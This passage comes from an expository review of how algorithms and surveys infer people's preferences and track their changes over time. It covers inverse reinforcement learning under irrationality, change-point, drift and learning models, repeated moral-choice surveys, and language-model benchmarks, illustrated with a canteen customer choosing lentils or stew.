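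None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. Evans and colleagues designed their algorithm to exclude the possibility that a person tries to do badly by her own standards. They also measured its accuracy against other people's judgments. If everyone shares the same normative assumptions, agreement with those judgments shows that the algorithm is built on the same assumptions. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a different standard of accuracy.

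### When irrationality is informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that irrational people can reveal more about what they want than rational ones. Suppose lentils are better for the customer than stew, by either 1 or 3 points. If she is perfectly rational, she always takes lentils, and an observer learns nothing about the size of the gap. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she takes lentils about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so an observer can infer the gap from how often she mistakenly takes stew.

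Chan and colleagues tested other biases on simulated people in small, randomly generated decision problems, varying the strength of each bias, such as how short-sighted or optimistic a person was. For every bias except an exaggerated response to losses, at least one setting made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so an observer gained less than 1% of the information needed to tell them apart. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared a lot about speed, so an observer gained about half of the information.

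This depends on the observer knowing the person's irrationality. If he doesn't know β, he can't work out the size of the gap from her percentages. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume noisy rationality but simulated a person with a different bias, the learner could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, often led to much better inferences than assuming noisy rationality.

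They used simulated people because a researcher can't score a guess about a real person's reward function without already knowing that function. Any method of finding it out would rest on assumptions about the person's biases, which is the problem they were studying.

Other researchers have asked how accurate the assumed planner has to be. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error, while noisy rationality tolerates many kinds. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one, and finds that very mild errors about the planner can lead to very large errors about the reward.

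A canteen customer who very slightly prefers lentils to stew should choose lentils 50.5% of the time, but a small habit that the model omits lowers this to 49.5%, so the learner infers that she prefers stew. Skalse and Abate's measure of error runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the overall scale of the rewards, so this mistake scores 1. That is less alarming than it sounds, because she barely cares which she eats. Their standard is also strict, because it requires a small error for every reward function the person might have. Chan and colleagues averaged over simulated cases, so their more encouraging results about approximate models can also be right.

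A learner could avoid specifying a planner by studying people whose rewards it already knows. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. They prove that with enough data it makes the best inferences the behaviour allows, as long as the people it later observes behave in the same way as those in the examples. This works well for robot tasks, where a researcher can tell a demonstrator which object to pick up. It is less clear where the correct rewards for the canteen customer's lunches would come from, because whoever labelled the examples would need normative assumptions to decide what each customer really wanted.

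### When rewards can change at every step

So far the person has had one reward function. Suppose instead that the customer's reward function can change every day. If each day's function gives 1 to the dish she took and 0 to the other, she is a perfect maximiser whatever she took, whether the record shows ten weeks of stew followed by lentils or was produced by tossing coins. This is a problem even if the observer knows for certain that she is rational.

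The same holds for noisily rational choice. Let π_t(a | s) be the probability that a person takes action a in state s at time t. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula of Cao and colleagues for all the rewards that would produce these probabilities:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ × E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here γ discounts the future, s′ is the next state, and ν_t(s) is the value to her of being in state s at time t. The observer can choose any numbers for ν, as long as ν is zero at the end, and each choice gives different rewards that explain her behaviour equally well. For example, if she walks from one place to another, she may like the second or dislike the first.

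In the canteen, today's lunch doesn't affect tomorrow's menu, so the ν terms add the same amount to both dishes. If she takes stew with probability 80%, its reward must exceed that of lentils by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But she eats only one lunch a day, which isn't enough to reveal that day's probability. To estimate it, an observer has to pool several days and assume that her preferences stayed the same, or at least similar, over those days. Every method for learning changing preferences needs some assumption of this kind.

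Shehab and colleagues consider the assumption that rewards change rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain it. It then marks a switch and starts a new period. Extending a period as far as possible never adds switches, because a reward function that explains a long period also explains any part of it. They prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible number of switches. If the customer's probability of taking stew were exactly 80% for ten weeks and 20% afterwards, the algorithm would find one switch, in the right place. If the probability fell by one point a day, it would find a switch every day.

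These guarantees assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities. Shehab and colleagues also tested the algorithm on samples of behaviour, using a simulated agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps while its rewards switched five times:

| Recorded runs | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

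With too little data, the algorithm missed switches but never reported too many. The larger difficulty is that every run repeats the same 50 steps with the same changes in reward. By the error bound that Shehab and colleagues use, an observer would need about 49,500 visits to the same square at the same step to estimate a choice probability to within one percentage point at their confidence level. The canteen customer goes through week eleven only once, and pooling data from many customers would help only if they all changed in the same way at the same time.

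Their other restriction lets rewards change at every step, but requires them to be mixtures of a few fixed features. For example, the simulated agent might care about reaching home and water, and care more about water as it gets thirsty. This resembles Dietrich and List's model, where the properties of the options stay the same and a person's motives change. The observer doesn't need to know the features in advance. He arranges the rewards in a table with one column per time step, and looks for the version of the table that needs the fewest features to produce all its columns. This is hard to compute exactly, so Shehab and colleagues solve an easier approximation. In their tests, the rewards they recovered also led to nearly the best behaviour on grids with new obstacles, and to better behaviour than rewards from an earlier method for changing rewards or from one that assumed constant rewards.

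Such a method can't recover the features uniquely. Suppose the customer's reward for a dish was 3 × taste + 1 × health in the first ten weeks and 1 × taste + 3 × health afterwards. Taste seems to have become less important to her and health more important. The same rewards, for every dish at every time, can also be written using the features "taste plus health" and "taste minus health". Her weights on these were 2 and 1 at first and 2 and −1 later, so under this description only one of her concerns changed. To compare their results with the truth, Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the real ones, which they knew because they had made them up.

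Both methods also assume a known, unchanging planner. If the customer had wanted lentils all along, given in to the smell of stew for ten weeks and then learned to resist it, both methods would output a change in her rewards in week eleven. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar ambiguity about advertising. If the customer had switched after seeing a poster for lentils, everything she does would be consistent either with her being rational and the poster changing what she wants, or with her still wanting stew and the poster overriding her judgment.

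## Algorithms that estimate changing preferences

No algorithm can learn preferences that may change in any way from one choice to the next, so each algorithm limits how they can change. Some allow a few sudden changes. Others assume that a person switches among a few sets of preferences, that her preferences change gradually, or that they change as she learns about her options. Algorithms with different assumptions can make different predictions from the same canteen record about what the customer will eat next month.

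### Sudden changes

Suppose an observer notes one of the customer's lunches each week for twenty weeks. She takes the stew in 8 of the first ten weeks and in 2 of the next ten. If her probability of taking it never changed, the best estimate is 50%, and the probability of this exact sequence is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

If the probability was 80% for ten weeks and 20% afterwards, the sequence has probability

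(0.8⁸ × 0.2²)² ≈ 0.000045

which is about 47 times higher. A change-point method compares such figures for different dates and numbers of changes. When it divides a record into periods, and period k contains a_k stews and b_k lentils, the likelihood is the product over all periods of

p_k^(a_k) × (1 − p_k)^(b_k)

where p_k is the probability of stew in that period.

Adding a change point never makes the best fit worse, and an account with a new period for every lunch would fit perfectly. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in effect divides the likelihood by √n for each parameter, where n is the number of choices. The change-point account has two more parameters than the constant one, the second probability and the date of the change. With 20 lunches, the penalty therefore divides its advantage by 20, reducing it from 47 to about 2.4,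 which is weak evidence. If the same proportions had held over 40 lunches, the advantage would have been about 2,200 before the penalty and 56 after it.

Even strong evidence of a change wouldn't show that her preference changed. Suppose the canteen raised the price of stew after week ten, and she chooses it with probability

P(stew) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − k × x)))

where g is how much more she likes stew than lentils at the old price, k is how much the price rise puts her off, and x is 0 before the rise and 1 after it. If g is 1.39 and k is 2.77, the probability is 80% before and 20% after.

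| Explanation | Likelihood compared with no change | Extra parameters | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference changed on an unknown date | 47 | 2 | 2.4 |
| The price rose on a known date | 47 | 1 | 10.6 |

The price explanation fits exactly as well, and it does better after the penalty because the observer reads the date off the price list instead of estimating it. But a change of preference on a date he knew beforehand, such as the day she visited a cattle farm, would also score 10.6. To tell the two explanations apart, the canteen could go back to the old price for ten weeks. She should then take the stew about eight times if the price was the reason, and about twice if her preference had changed.

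### Switching among modes

A change-point method treats the old preference as gone, whereas a switching model allows it to return. Suppose the customer takes stew 80% of the time in a stew mode and 20% of the time in a lentil mode, and has a 5% chance of switching modes each week. If she is in the lentil mode in week twenty, there is a 67% chance that she will be in it in week thirty. The probability that she takes stew in week thirty is then about 40%, compared with 20% if the change were permanent. A record with only one switch provides little evidence about which prediction is right.

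With a longer record, the order of her choices would help distinguish her from someone who is indifferent. Over many years, both would take each dish about half the time, so their totals would look the same. But her choices in consecutive weeks would match about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the indifferent person.

In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019), Basu, Bıyık and colleagues used the order of people's answers to learn how they want a self-driving car to behave. A person might usually want her car to let others merge, but become impatient after someone cuts in. If researchers ask her about unrelated scenes, her impatience looks like random error. Basu and colleagues therefore linked their questions. A user watched an opening scene, chose between two ways it could continue, and then chose between two continuations of the one she had picked.

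In their model, mode j has its own weights w_j on features φ such as speed and distance to other cars. A user in that mode chooses continuation A with probability proportional to exp(w_j · φ(A)). After a scene x, her probability of moving from mode i to mode j is proportional to

G_ij × exp(v_j · φ(x))

where G_ij is the designer's estimate of how readily people make that move, and v_j describes which scenes bring on mode j. Since nobody observes the modes, the likelihood of her two answers a₁ and a₂ adds up every possible pair of modes m₁ and m₂:

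P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(m₁ | x₀) × P(a₁ | m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁, x₁) × P(a₂ | m₂)

Here x₀ is the opening scene and x₁ is the continuation she chose.

With simulated users who had two modes, the estimated weights approached the true ones, even when the users made random errors. The weights that govern switching took more questions to learn. In a less encouraging test with ten real people, the two modes that the algorithm learned for each person differed by only 6% to 12% in average reward. Participants rated cars that used the learned weights higher than cars with altered or random ones, but their preference between the two learned modes did not depend significantly on the mode they were supposed to be in.

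Basu and colleagues suggest that safe, legal driving leaves little room for the two sets of weights to differ, and that a simulated road may not make anyone angry. Or perhaps these people didn't switch. The algorithm would have returned two modes for anyone, because the researchers set the number at two. They also didn't compare the pair with a single set of weights learned from the same people, which might have received equally good ratings.

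### Gradual drift

Drift models let a person's weights change at every step, but make large steps unlikely. A common version is

w_t = w_{t−1} + δ_t

where the steps δ_t are independent and normally distributed around zero. An algorithm combines this assumption with a model of choice, usually noisy rationality, and estimates the whole path of weights at once. Each choice therefore also affects the estimates for the weeks before and after it.

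The assumed size of a typical step strongly affects the estimate when the record is short. For the probability of choosing stew to fall from 80% to 20%, the difference in utility between stew and lentils has to fall from 1.39 to −1.39. If weekly steps have a standard deviation of 0.5, ten equal steps are about a million times more probable than one jump followed by nine weeks without change. The customer's choices are only about twice as probable under the jump as under the equal steps, if the exceptions are spread evenly. The algorithm will therefore estimate a gradual shift away from stew, even if she changed her mind overnight. With many more choices per week, the data could outweigh the assumption about step size.

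In 2022, Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow applied a drift model to mice in a maze. They represented a mouse's rewards as a weighted sum of fixed maps of the maze and let the weights vary over time. If a mouse's weight on the place with water falls during a session, the mouse may be less thirsty. Whether that counts as a change in preference depends on whether thirst is part of the mouse's circumstances.

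In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) applied a drift model to doctors' decisions about American liver transplants, using data on patients who registered between 1995 and 2020. For each donated organ, the algorithm compared the patient who received it with the others on the waiting list. It then estimated how much weight doctors gave to eight features, including age, blood type mismatch and several laboratory results.

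Two of those results, creatinine and a measure of blood clotting called INR, were among the least important features in 2000 but became much more important over the following years. In 2002, the transplant system introduced a severity score called MELD that relies heavily on both. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority for conditions that the score doesn't capture. It rose again after 2015, when a cap on such exceptions took effect. The algorithm was not given information about any of these events, so the match is good evidence that it can detect changes in practice.

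It is much weaker evidence that the doctors' preferences changed. A doctor who follows a new scoring rule may care about the same things as before, like a customer who switches to lentils because stew costs more. The result for bilirubin also fits the scoring change less well, because bilirubin is part of the same score but its weight didn't rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin counts for less in the score and may have mattered more once patients were sicker. That may be true, but they chose this explanation after seeing the date. They describe their method as a tool for investigating behaviour and don't claim that it identifies anyone's real intentions.

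### Change through learning

Hüyük and colleagues also built an algorithm for people who change because they learn. It treats a person as holding a belief about how good an option is and updating it after each experience. With one option, if her belief has mean m and variance v, and she then has an experience worth r, her new mean is

m′ = (m/v + r/s²) / (1/v + 1/s²)

where s² is how much single experiences vary. Her new variance is 1/(1/v + 1/s²), so each further experience changes her mind less.

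Suppose the canteen customer knows that stew is worth 6 to her. She expects lentils to be worth 4, with a variance of 4, and single lunches also vary by 4. In fact she enjoys lentils at 8 whenever she tries them. In the algorithm's model, a person draws a value at random from her belief each time and chooses as if it were true. If she does this without any further error, her choices change as follows:

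| Lentil lunches so far | Expected value of lentils | Probability of taking lentils |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 16% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 72% |
| 3 | 7.0 | 84% |

This would produce a record much like hers if her two lentil lunches in the first ten weeks came near the end. Her enjoyment of each dish would have stayed the same, and a spoonful of lentils in week one might have made her switch sooner. A drift model fitted to the same record would attribute the switch to changing weights.

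The observer sees what the person chose but not how much she enjoyed it. The algorithm therefore starts with guesses about her first belief and the true value of each feature. It fills in experiences that would make her choices plausible, adjusts the guesses to fit those experiences, and repeats.

To check accuracy, Hüyük and colleagues needed decision-makers whose beliefs they knew. They took real patients and organs but had seven kinds of simulated doctor match them. Four of the seven show the pattern. The figures are the average error in the estimated weights, so lower is better:

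| Simulated doctor | Equal weights for all features | Constant weights | Change points, five periods | Drift | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.201 | 0.120 |
| Learns from each case | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.334 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Changes once, suddenly | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.294 | 0.150 | 0.234 |
| Changes steadily | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.282 | 0.134 | 0.153 |

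The learning algorithm did best with doctors who learned in the way it assumes and with the one who never changed. The drift algorithm did best with the other two. Surprisingly, it did far better with the doctor who changed suddenly than the change-point method did, which was worse than assuming no change at all. Hüyük and colleagues explain that the change-point method estimates each period separately, from less data. It also had to divide the record into five periods although this doctor changed only once, so the test doesn't show that change-point methods work badly for people who change suddenly.

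When the researchers estimated every decision's weights independently, the error rose to about 1.1, more than twice the error from giving every feature the same weight, as one would expect if preferences can't be learned without some restriction. Some differences in the table are unreliable because each figure is an average of only five runs. For the doctor who never changes, the mean error under constant weights has a standard error of 0.24, almost as large as the mean itself.

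### Changes that researchers invent

Tests on simulated people can show whether an algorithm recovers preferences when its assumptions hold, how many choices it needs, and how badly it does when those assumptions fail. If it can't recover the preferences of simulated people who fit its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it with anyone else. But whoever writes the simulator decides whether preferences jump, drift or change through learning, so the algorithm that performs best may just be the one whose assumptions best match the simulator's.

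This limits what newer work can show as well. Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, built a program that adjusts its own priorities as it acts. In one task it queues for food and has to balance energy against fairness, since waiting may leave it starving and pushing in is unfair. It keeps a probability distribution over weightings ω of its goals and updates it according to

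P(ω | recent results) ∝ P₀(ω) × exp(β × (ω · G))

where P₀ is its starting distribution and G lists how well it has recently done, or expects to do, on each goal.

The program got food in 40% of trials, compared with 25% for the best of the main alternatives. In a maze with changing deadlines and hazards, it succeeded in 59% of trials, while programs with fixed or rule-based priorities succeeded in about 1% or fewer. The researchers designed both tasks so that no fixed set of priorities would work. The results show that changing priorities can help a program in such environments. The researchers acknowledge that their reliance on controlled simulations is a key limitation.

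The program doesn't observe anyone's choices, and its update rule would be a strange way to learn what a person wants. Suppose recent results are 2 for fairness and 0 for energy. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, a weighting that puts 80% on fairness becomes exp(1.6 − 0.4) ≈ 3.3 times as probable as one that puts 20% on it. The rule therefore shifts weight toward whichever goals are going well. The program's training also includes a term that discourages weight on goals that are currently out of reach, much as Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes. This may describe how people cope with setbacks, but a helper who used the rule would conclude that a hungry person cares less about food when there is none.

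*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) learns which of language models' answers a user will rate highly, without changing the models. It predicts the user's rating of each answer, adds a bonus if the prediction is uncertain, and shows the answer with the highest total. It then receives the user's rating of that answer only. Other researchers have tested whether language models themselves can follow a user's changed preferences. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used real people's ratings but invented the changes in their preferences.

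The difficulty is that such a program becomes more confident as it collects ratings, and may stop trying alternatives just before a user changes. A common remedy is to forget all old data at the same rate. But someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones may still want formal language, and uniform forgetting would make the program relearn that too. When PEARL's prediction is off by more than the user's recent average, it therefore increases its uncertainty only about answers like the one it showed:

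V ← V + η × (r − r̂)² × g gᵀ

V is a matrix of the program's uncertainties, r and r̂ are the actual and predicted ratings, g describes the answer's features, and η is a small constant. Suppose η is 0.01, the prediction is off by 0.5, and g has a 1 for length and a 0 for formality. The update adds 0.0025 to the uncertainty about length and nothing to the uncertainty about formality.

The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored answers from 21 language models. After the program had trained on some of the data, the researchers turned some users' ratings upside down, so that a score of 0.9 became 0.1. The table gives the average rating of the answers each method chose after ten passes through the data:

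| Users with inverted ratings | Random choice | No further learning | Always the highest prediction | PEARL without selective forgetting | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.667 |

A program that stopped learning did worse than chance when most users' preferences had changed. Selective forgetting added 2.5 points on a 100-point scale when half the users' preferences had changed. The best method that used only a window of recent data scored 0.560, so forgetting everything at the same rate was worse than not forgetting. When no users' preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always showing the answer with the highest prediction scored 0.684, a difference that was not statistically significant.

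These comparisons of algorithms are useful, but the simulated change in preferences is odd. The test inverts all of the ratings of some users, which reverses everything they liked, presumably including accuracy and fluency. The argument for selective forgetting was that people usually change in only a few respects. The ten passes are also generous, because each user had only about three conversations, and a real user whose tastes had changed would not repeat them ten times while the program caught up. After the first pass, with half the users inverted, PEARL scored 0.544 and always showing the highest prediction scored 0.541, which was not a significant difference either.

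Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tried a gradual change, in which 75% of users moved to inverted ratings over three passes and then stayed there. In this test, selective forgetting added only 0.2 points by the tenth pass. They didn't test preferences that keep drifting at a steady rate, because they consider this unrealistic and expect people to settle after a period of change. Checking that expectation requires asking the same people again over a long enough time.

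## Surveys that ask the same people again

Most researchers who survey people about their preferences ask each question once, so they can't tell whether someone would give the same answer next week. A few have asked the same people again, some about imaginary kidney patients and others about everyday likes and dislikes.

### Who should get the kidney

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 82 people, in which participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs of patients came up repeatedly. Participants hardly ever changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on pairs that divided opinion they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Few of these changes can have been accidental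 clicks, because participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it in less than 2% of trials.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with many more people. They planned five sessions of 60 pairs of patients each, and consecutive sessions were about two days apart on average. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. In two of these pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

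For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a person departed from their most common answer. The average ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their most common answer about 38% of the time, so most participants were far from answering at random. But the measure does not depend on the order of the answers. A participant who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times, much as the canteen customer switched dishes, would score 50% and look less stable than someone answering by coin toss.

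Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the whole group might have changed its answers more often than these 404 did. Those who finished took only about eight days on average, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes might take longer.

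### Changed judgement or noise

To separate changed judgement from noise, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The model gives every feature a weight. They then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, beyond what chance would produce. Someone who only wavers on a few hard pairs should have similar weights in every session, whereas someone whose judgement has changed should not. Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

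| Group | People | How their models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied increasingly on the most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | The same, but started with more features |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

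The evidence that these groups changed in different ways is weaker than the table suggests. Eight weights are hard to estimate accurately from 60 choices, so the models from two sessions would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a similar problem with people's ratings of AI answers, where personal weights estimated from short histories reproduced poorly. The weights are also harder to estimate for people who answer erratically, which could explain why unstable answers and unstable models so often occurred together. The fourth group's "model shift" rose steeply from session to session, but it is a running total of squared changes, so it can never fall.

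Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers were not just random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. But noise would produce the same pattern, since a noisily rational person with constant preferences also changes answers more often when two options score about the same.

The researchers also trained models to predict answers that were not in the training data. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some difference was inevitable, because no model given only the two patients can correctly predict two opposite answers to the same question.

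A better sign of change is that the errors grew over time. In the researchers' regression for the fourth group, the error rate of models trained on the first session was about 4 percentage points higher by the end of the study than just after training. Constant noise wouldn't cause this increase, but either a change in judgement or growing carelessness would. The models from two sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12) and the longest gaps came mostly from people who had stayed to the end.

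A sharper test is available. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, treat differences between a person's answers within one session as error, and allow true preferences to differ between sessions. Suppose that people slip 10% of the time. Two answers from the same session will then differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. If nobody changes their mind, answers from different sessions will also differ in 18% of cases. If 15% of people have really changed their minds in between, the figure will be

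0.85 × 18% + 0.15 × 82% ≈ 28%

The kidney study showed every repeated pair twice per session, so it has the data for this comparison, but the paper doesn't report the two rates separately. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so someone else could calculate both rates. A higher rate between sessions would still not prove that people had reconsidered, because a bad mood that lasts a whole session could also cause it.

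Some participants may not have had a ranking of the patients that could change. In one of the pairs with four features on each side, the first patient has waited longer, could work more hours and has no criminal record, while the second would gain more years of life and has more dependants. If someone finds these claims incommensurable but has to choose, as the survey required, she can pick differently each time without making a mistake or changing her mind. Adding a year of life to one patient's gain and asking again would have been a version of the small-improvement test, though with the same ambiguities as before.

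*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks them for one. That is believable for people who have never thought about allocating kidneys, but it can't be true of all their answers, because Boerstler and colleagues' participants chose the same patient at least 99% of the time in the easy cases of the second study.

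Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. They conclude that choices alone don't distinguish the two, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Those reasons may not be fully reliable either. Among the people who finished all five sessions of their study, those with the most stable answers said they had considered more features than their choices reflected.

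### Before and after life events

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about matters such as food, daily routines and risk. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

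The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 22%. The result depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Smallest move that counts | Events that changed preferences |
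|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Rating noise could account for some of these changes. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points or more, about 17.5% of events would still meet the definition. In those events, an average of 2.2 ratings would have moved by that much. The actual average was 2.6, so large moves clustered more than they would under independent noise. This is some evidence that events affect related preferences together, but a participant who rushed through one of the two surveys would also produce a cluster.

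Li and colleagues left out the obvious comparison, which is with events that people planned but then postponed or cancelled. If large shifts had also followed 15% of those, the events would explain very little. Researchers could also measure how much each person's ratings normally vary. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse gave adults the same kinds of cognitive test three times within about two weeks, and found that their scores varied as much as would be expected from 15 to 25 years of ageing. He proposed measuring change in units of each person's short-term variability.

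Even a real change in ratings may not be a change in preference, if preference means a ranking. If someone's ratings of lentils and stew both rise by three points, she still prefers the same dish. And because the events were new experiences, some participants may only have learned what something was like, as the canteen customer might by trying the lentils for the first time. The sample was also unusual, since about 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

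Participants kept rating the affected preferences in later surveys, so the data could help test whether people's preferences stabilize after a change, as Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy expect. The 17.5% figure comes only from ratings two weeks apart, so it includes both lasting and brief changes.

### Language models and outdated preferences

Li and colleagues used these results to set how often preferences change in a test for language models. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes change after a life event. The users mention these events but don't state their new preferences. In one example, a restaurant owner likes to hear stories when she needs encouragement, but after several events she prefers step-by-step plans. When she later asks for a "confidence jolt" before a radio debate, the model must choose among five replies,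 including one that tells a story and one that gives her a plan.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten of the models scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the researchers kept a candidate question only if five language models all answered it incorrectly without the conversation history. Only 9.4% of the candidates passed this filter.

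The filter removes questions that a model could answer by picking the reply that sounds best, but it also selects questions whose correct reply looks unattractive. A model that makes little use of the history, and prefers similar replies to the five models used for filtering, will do worse than chance. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by about 12 points. The scores therefore don't indicate how often an assistant would misjudge a user in ordinary conversation.

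Comparisons between questions are more informative, and in those a changed preference had little effect. The models did badly on both kinds of question, averaging 25.1% accuracy on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies matched the old preference. On average, models chose that reply in 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

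All 25 models exceeded 25%, but the result depends on which language model wrote the questions. Li and colleagues used three to generate the users and their conversations. The average rate was 38.2% on questions from OpenAI's o3, 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash, so nearly all of the excess over 25% came from o3's questions. The rate was 47.7% on a separate set of questions about preferences users had expressed within the previous two weeks. The tendency may well be real, but its size seems to depend a great deal on the test.

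The researchers also tried two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the right passage was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Both still made many errors, which suggests that they also had trouble applying a preference they had just read.

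It is less clear that the models should have inferred the change. In a check on 60 questions, a majority of the three human annotators picked the intended new preference 87% of the time, after seeing the old preference and what the user said about the event. But in the survey of real people, fewer than one in five events were followed by a large shift of the kind the researchers counted. An assistant that hears about a promotion and keeps its user's old settings will often be right. It could also ask the user, but the test doesn't allow that. In 109 of the 200 questions, the life event was the only evidence of the change. Astra scored 20% on these questions and Argon scored 51%.

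Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoArena* that tests of this kind often change a preference only once. Their own test repeatedly changes user preferences, software and computer workflows, and AI agents averaged 39.6% across the three areas.

### Forecasting one's own preferences

Someone who buys a yearly meal plan has to predict what she will like months from now. Economists call one common error projection bias: people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. In the usual model, a person who will rate a dish at F in the future and rates it at P today predicts

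(1 − α) × F + α × P

where α measures the bias. If the canteen customer rates lentils at 3 today and will rate them at 7 in six months, then with α = 0.5 she predicts 5. Projection bias would also explain why the workers in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment chose less healthy snacks for the following week if they were probably hungry when they chose.

Participants in the HorizonBench surveys forecast their own later ratings. Li and colleagues suggest using these forecasts to test for projection bias, which would make forecasts change less over time than the ratings people later give. Noise in the ratings would have the same effect. If someone's liking for lentils stays at 5 but her ratings vary between 4 and 6, the best forecast is a constant 5, which will seem to show too little change. A better test would use changes that go in the same direction for most people. If beginners at running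 came to rate it two points higher on average, but had forecast a rise of only one point, noise would not explain the difference.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied change over longer periods in *The end of history illusion*, using more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds. At every age, people reported more change than those ten years younger predicted. People also overpaid for future chances to enjoy things they currently liked.

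The comparison relies on memory, so if people exaggerate how different they used to be, the younger group's predictions could be accurate and still look too low. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the finding would be easier to believe with data on actual change.

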